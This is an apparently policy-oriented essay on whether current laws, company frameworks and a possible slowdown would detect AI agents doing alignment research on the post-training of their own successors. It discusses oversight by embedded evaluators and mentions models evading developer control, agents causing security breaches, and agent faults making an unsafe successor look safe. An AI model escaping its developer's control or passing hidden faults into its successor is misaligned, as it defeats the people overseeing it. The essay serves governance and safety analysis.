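Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gives every token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. This is a reasonable measure of pretraining, which teaches prediction, but a poor one of post-training. Training that made a model reliable enough to complete long proofs might hardly change its perplexity on ordinary text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If the other evaluations didn't include research ability, the test case could stay within these limits at any speed.

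OpenAI has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). That doesn't restrict the test case either, as long as people still pretrain the models and approve the results.

Of these measures, embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access, seem the most likely to detect the loop. Amodei proposed them in September, and Anthropic has since begun to work with some. The evaluators could see that agents had done the post-training, ask for a comparison with a successor trained without the agents' work, and report the difference, without needing a definition of self-improvement. Under Amodei's proposal, though, the authority to block a model comes from mandatory testing, so evaluators who found a problem would have to persuade someone else to act.

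### Laws on models used inside the company

In the test case, everything happens inside the company until it releases the successor, so a law that applies only at release would come too late. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also covers internal use. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

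The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Faster research is not one of these forms, so a developer would not have to report merely that its alignment agents had doubled the pace of its research, though it would have to report an assessment that they might escape its control.

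New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, so it probably adds few further limits.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers that put general-purpose models on the market. Its preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exemption covers an agent that post-trains a commercial product. In practice the exemption may matter little, because developers tend to run research agents on models that they also sell. The code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the Act, lists the automation of AI research among the capabilities that may create systemic risk. It also calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life. The code comes closer than the Californian law to covering an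 agent that does alignment research on its successor, though a developer would still have to connect faster research to some serious harm.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The policy's definition of systemic risk includes risk from developing, storing and using a model, as well as from deploying it. The policy can therefore cover agents that do alignment research on the post-training of their successors, but it only helps if the company's assessors look for gradual gains in research ability.

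In a published framework, Anthropic proposes a law that would require developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development. Developers would also answer to a government agency that could act on the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the list includes automated research because it could make the other three risks worse. Under this law, the effect of the agents' work would count, even if the developer called the work alignment research.

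### Whether a slowdown should exempt alignment work

The main argument for exempting alignment research from a slowdown is that the slowdown is meant to give alignment time to catch up. Suppose alignment researchers need 12 more months to prepare for a capability level that models will reach in 10. If a slowdown halves the speed of both kinds of research, models reach that level after 20 months, but the researchers aren't ready until month 24. If it halves only the speed of capability research, the researchers are ready eight months before models reach that level. Alignment research may also need help more than capability research does, because its results take longer to check.

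The ten-failure study gives the exemption some support, because its fixes made small models safer without making them generally more capable. If the same holds for larger models, stopping such work would give up a good deal of safety and barely slow capability gains.

However, it is difficult to say which work counts as alignment. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow human intentions, and it later helped turn language models into successful products. Research agents can also use the same methods to align a model or to make it more commercially useful. If a slowdown exempted alignment, developers would have a reason to classify more of their work as alignment, and some would sincerely believe the classification was correct.

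An exemption could also remove checks where they matter most. An alignment research agent has the same tool access as any other agent, so it could cause the same kind of breach. Its faults can pass into the successor through the data it writes, and errors in alignment research are the most likely to make an unsafe model look safe.

These objections are stronger against exempting alignment work from review than against letting it continue during a slowdown. OpenAI's approach in August seems about right. It held alignment work to the same security standard as other work but let it resume first. Rules for a slowdown could similarly let agents search for alignment methods on small models, where a method that also improved research ability would do little to speed up frontier development. The rules would still require a full review before anyone used a method on a successor.

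Searches on the frontier model itself are the difficult case. Methods found on small models sometimes fail on large ones, as happened in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, so exempting only small models might leave out the most important alignment work. But exempting frontier models is hard to justify until someone has measured whether the work makes those models better researchers.
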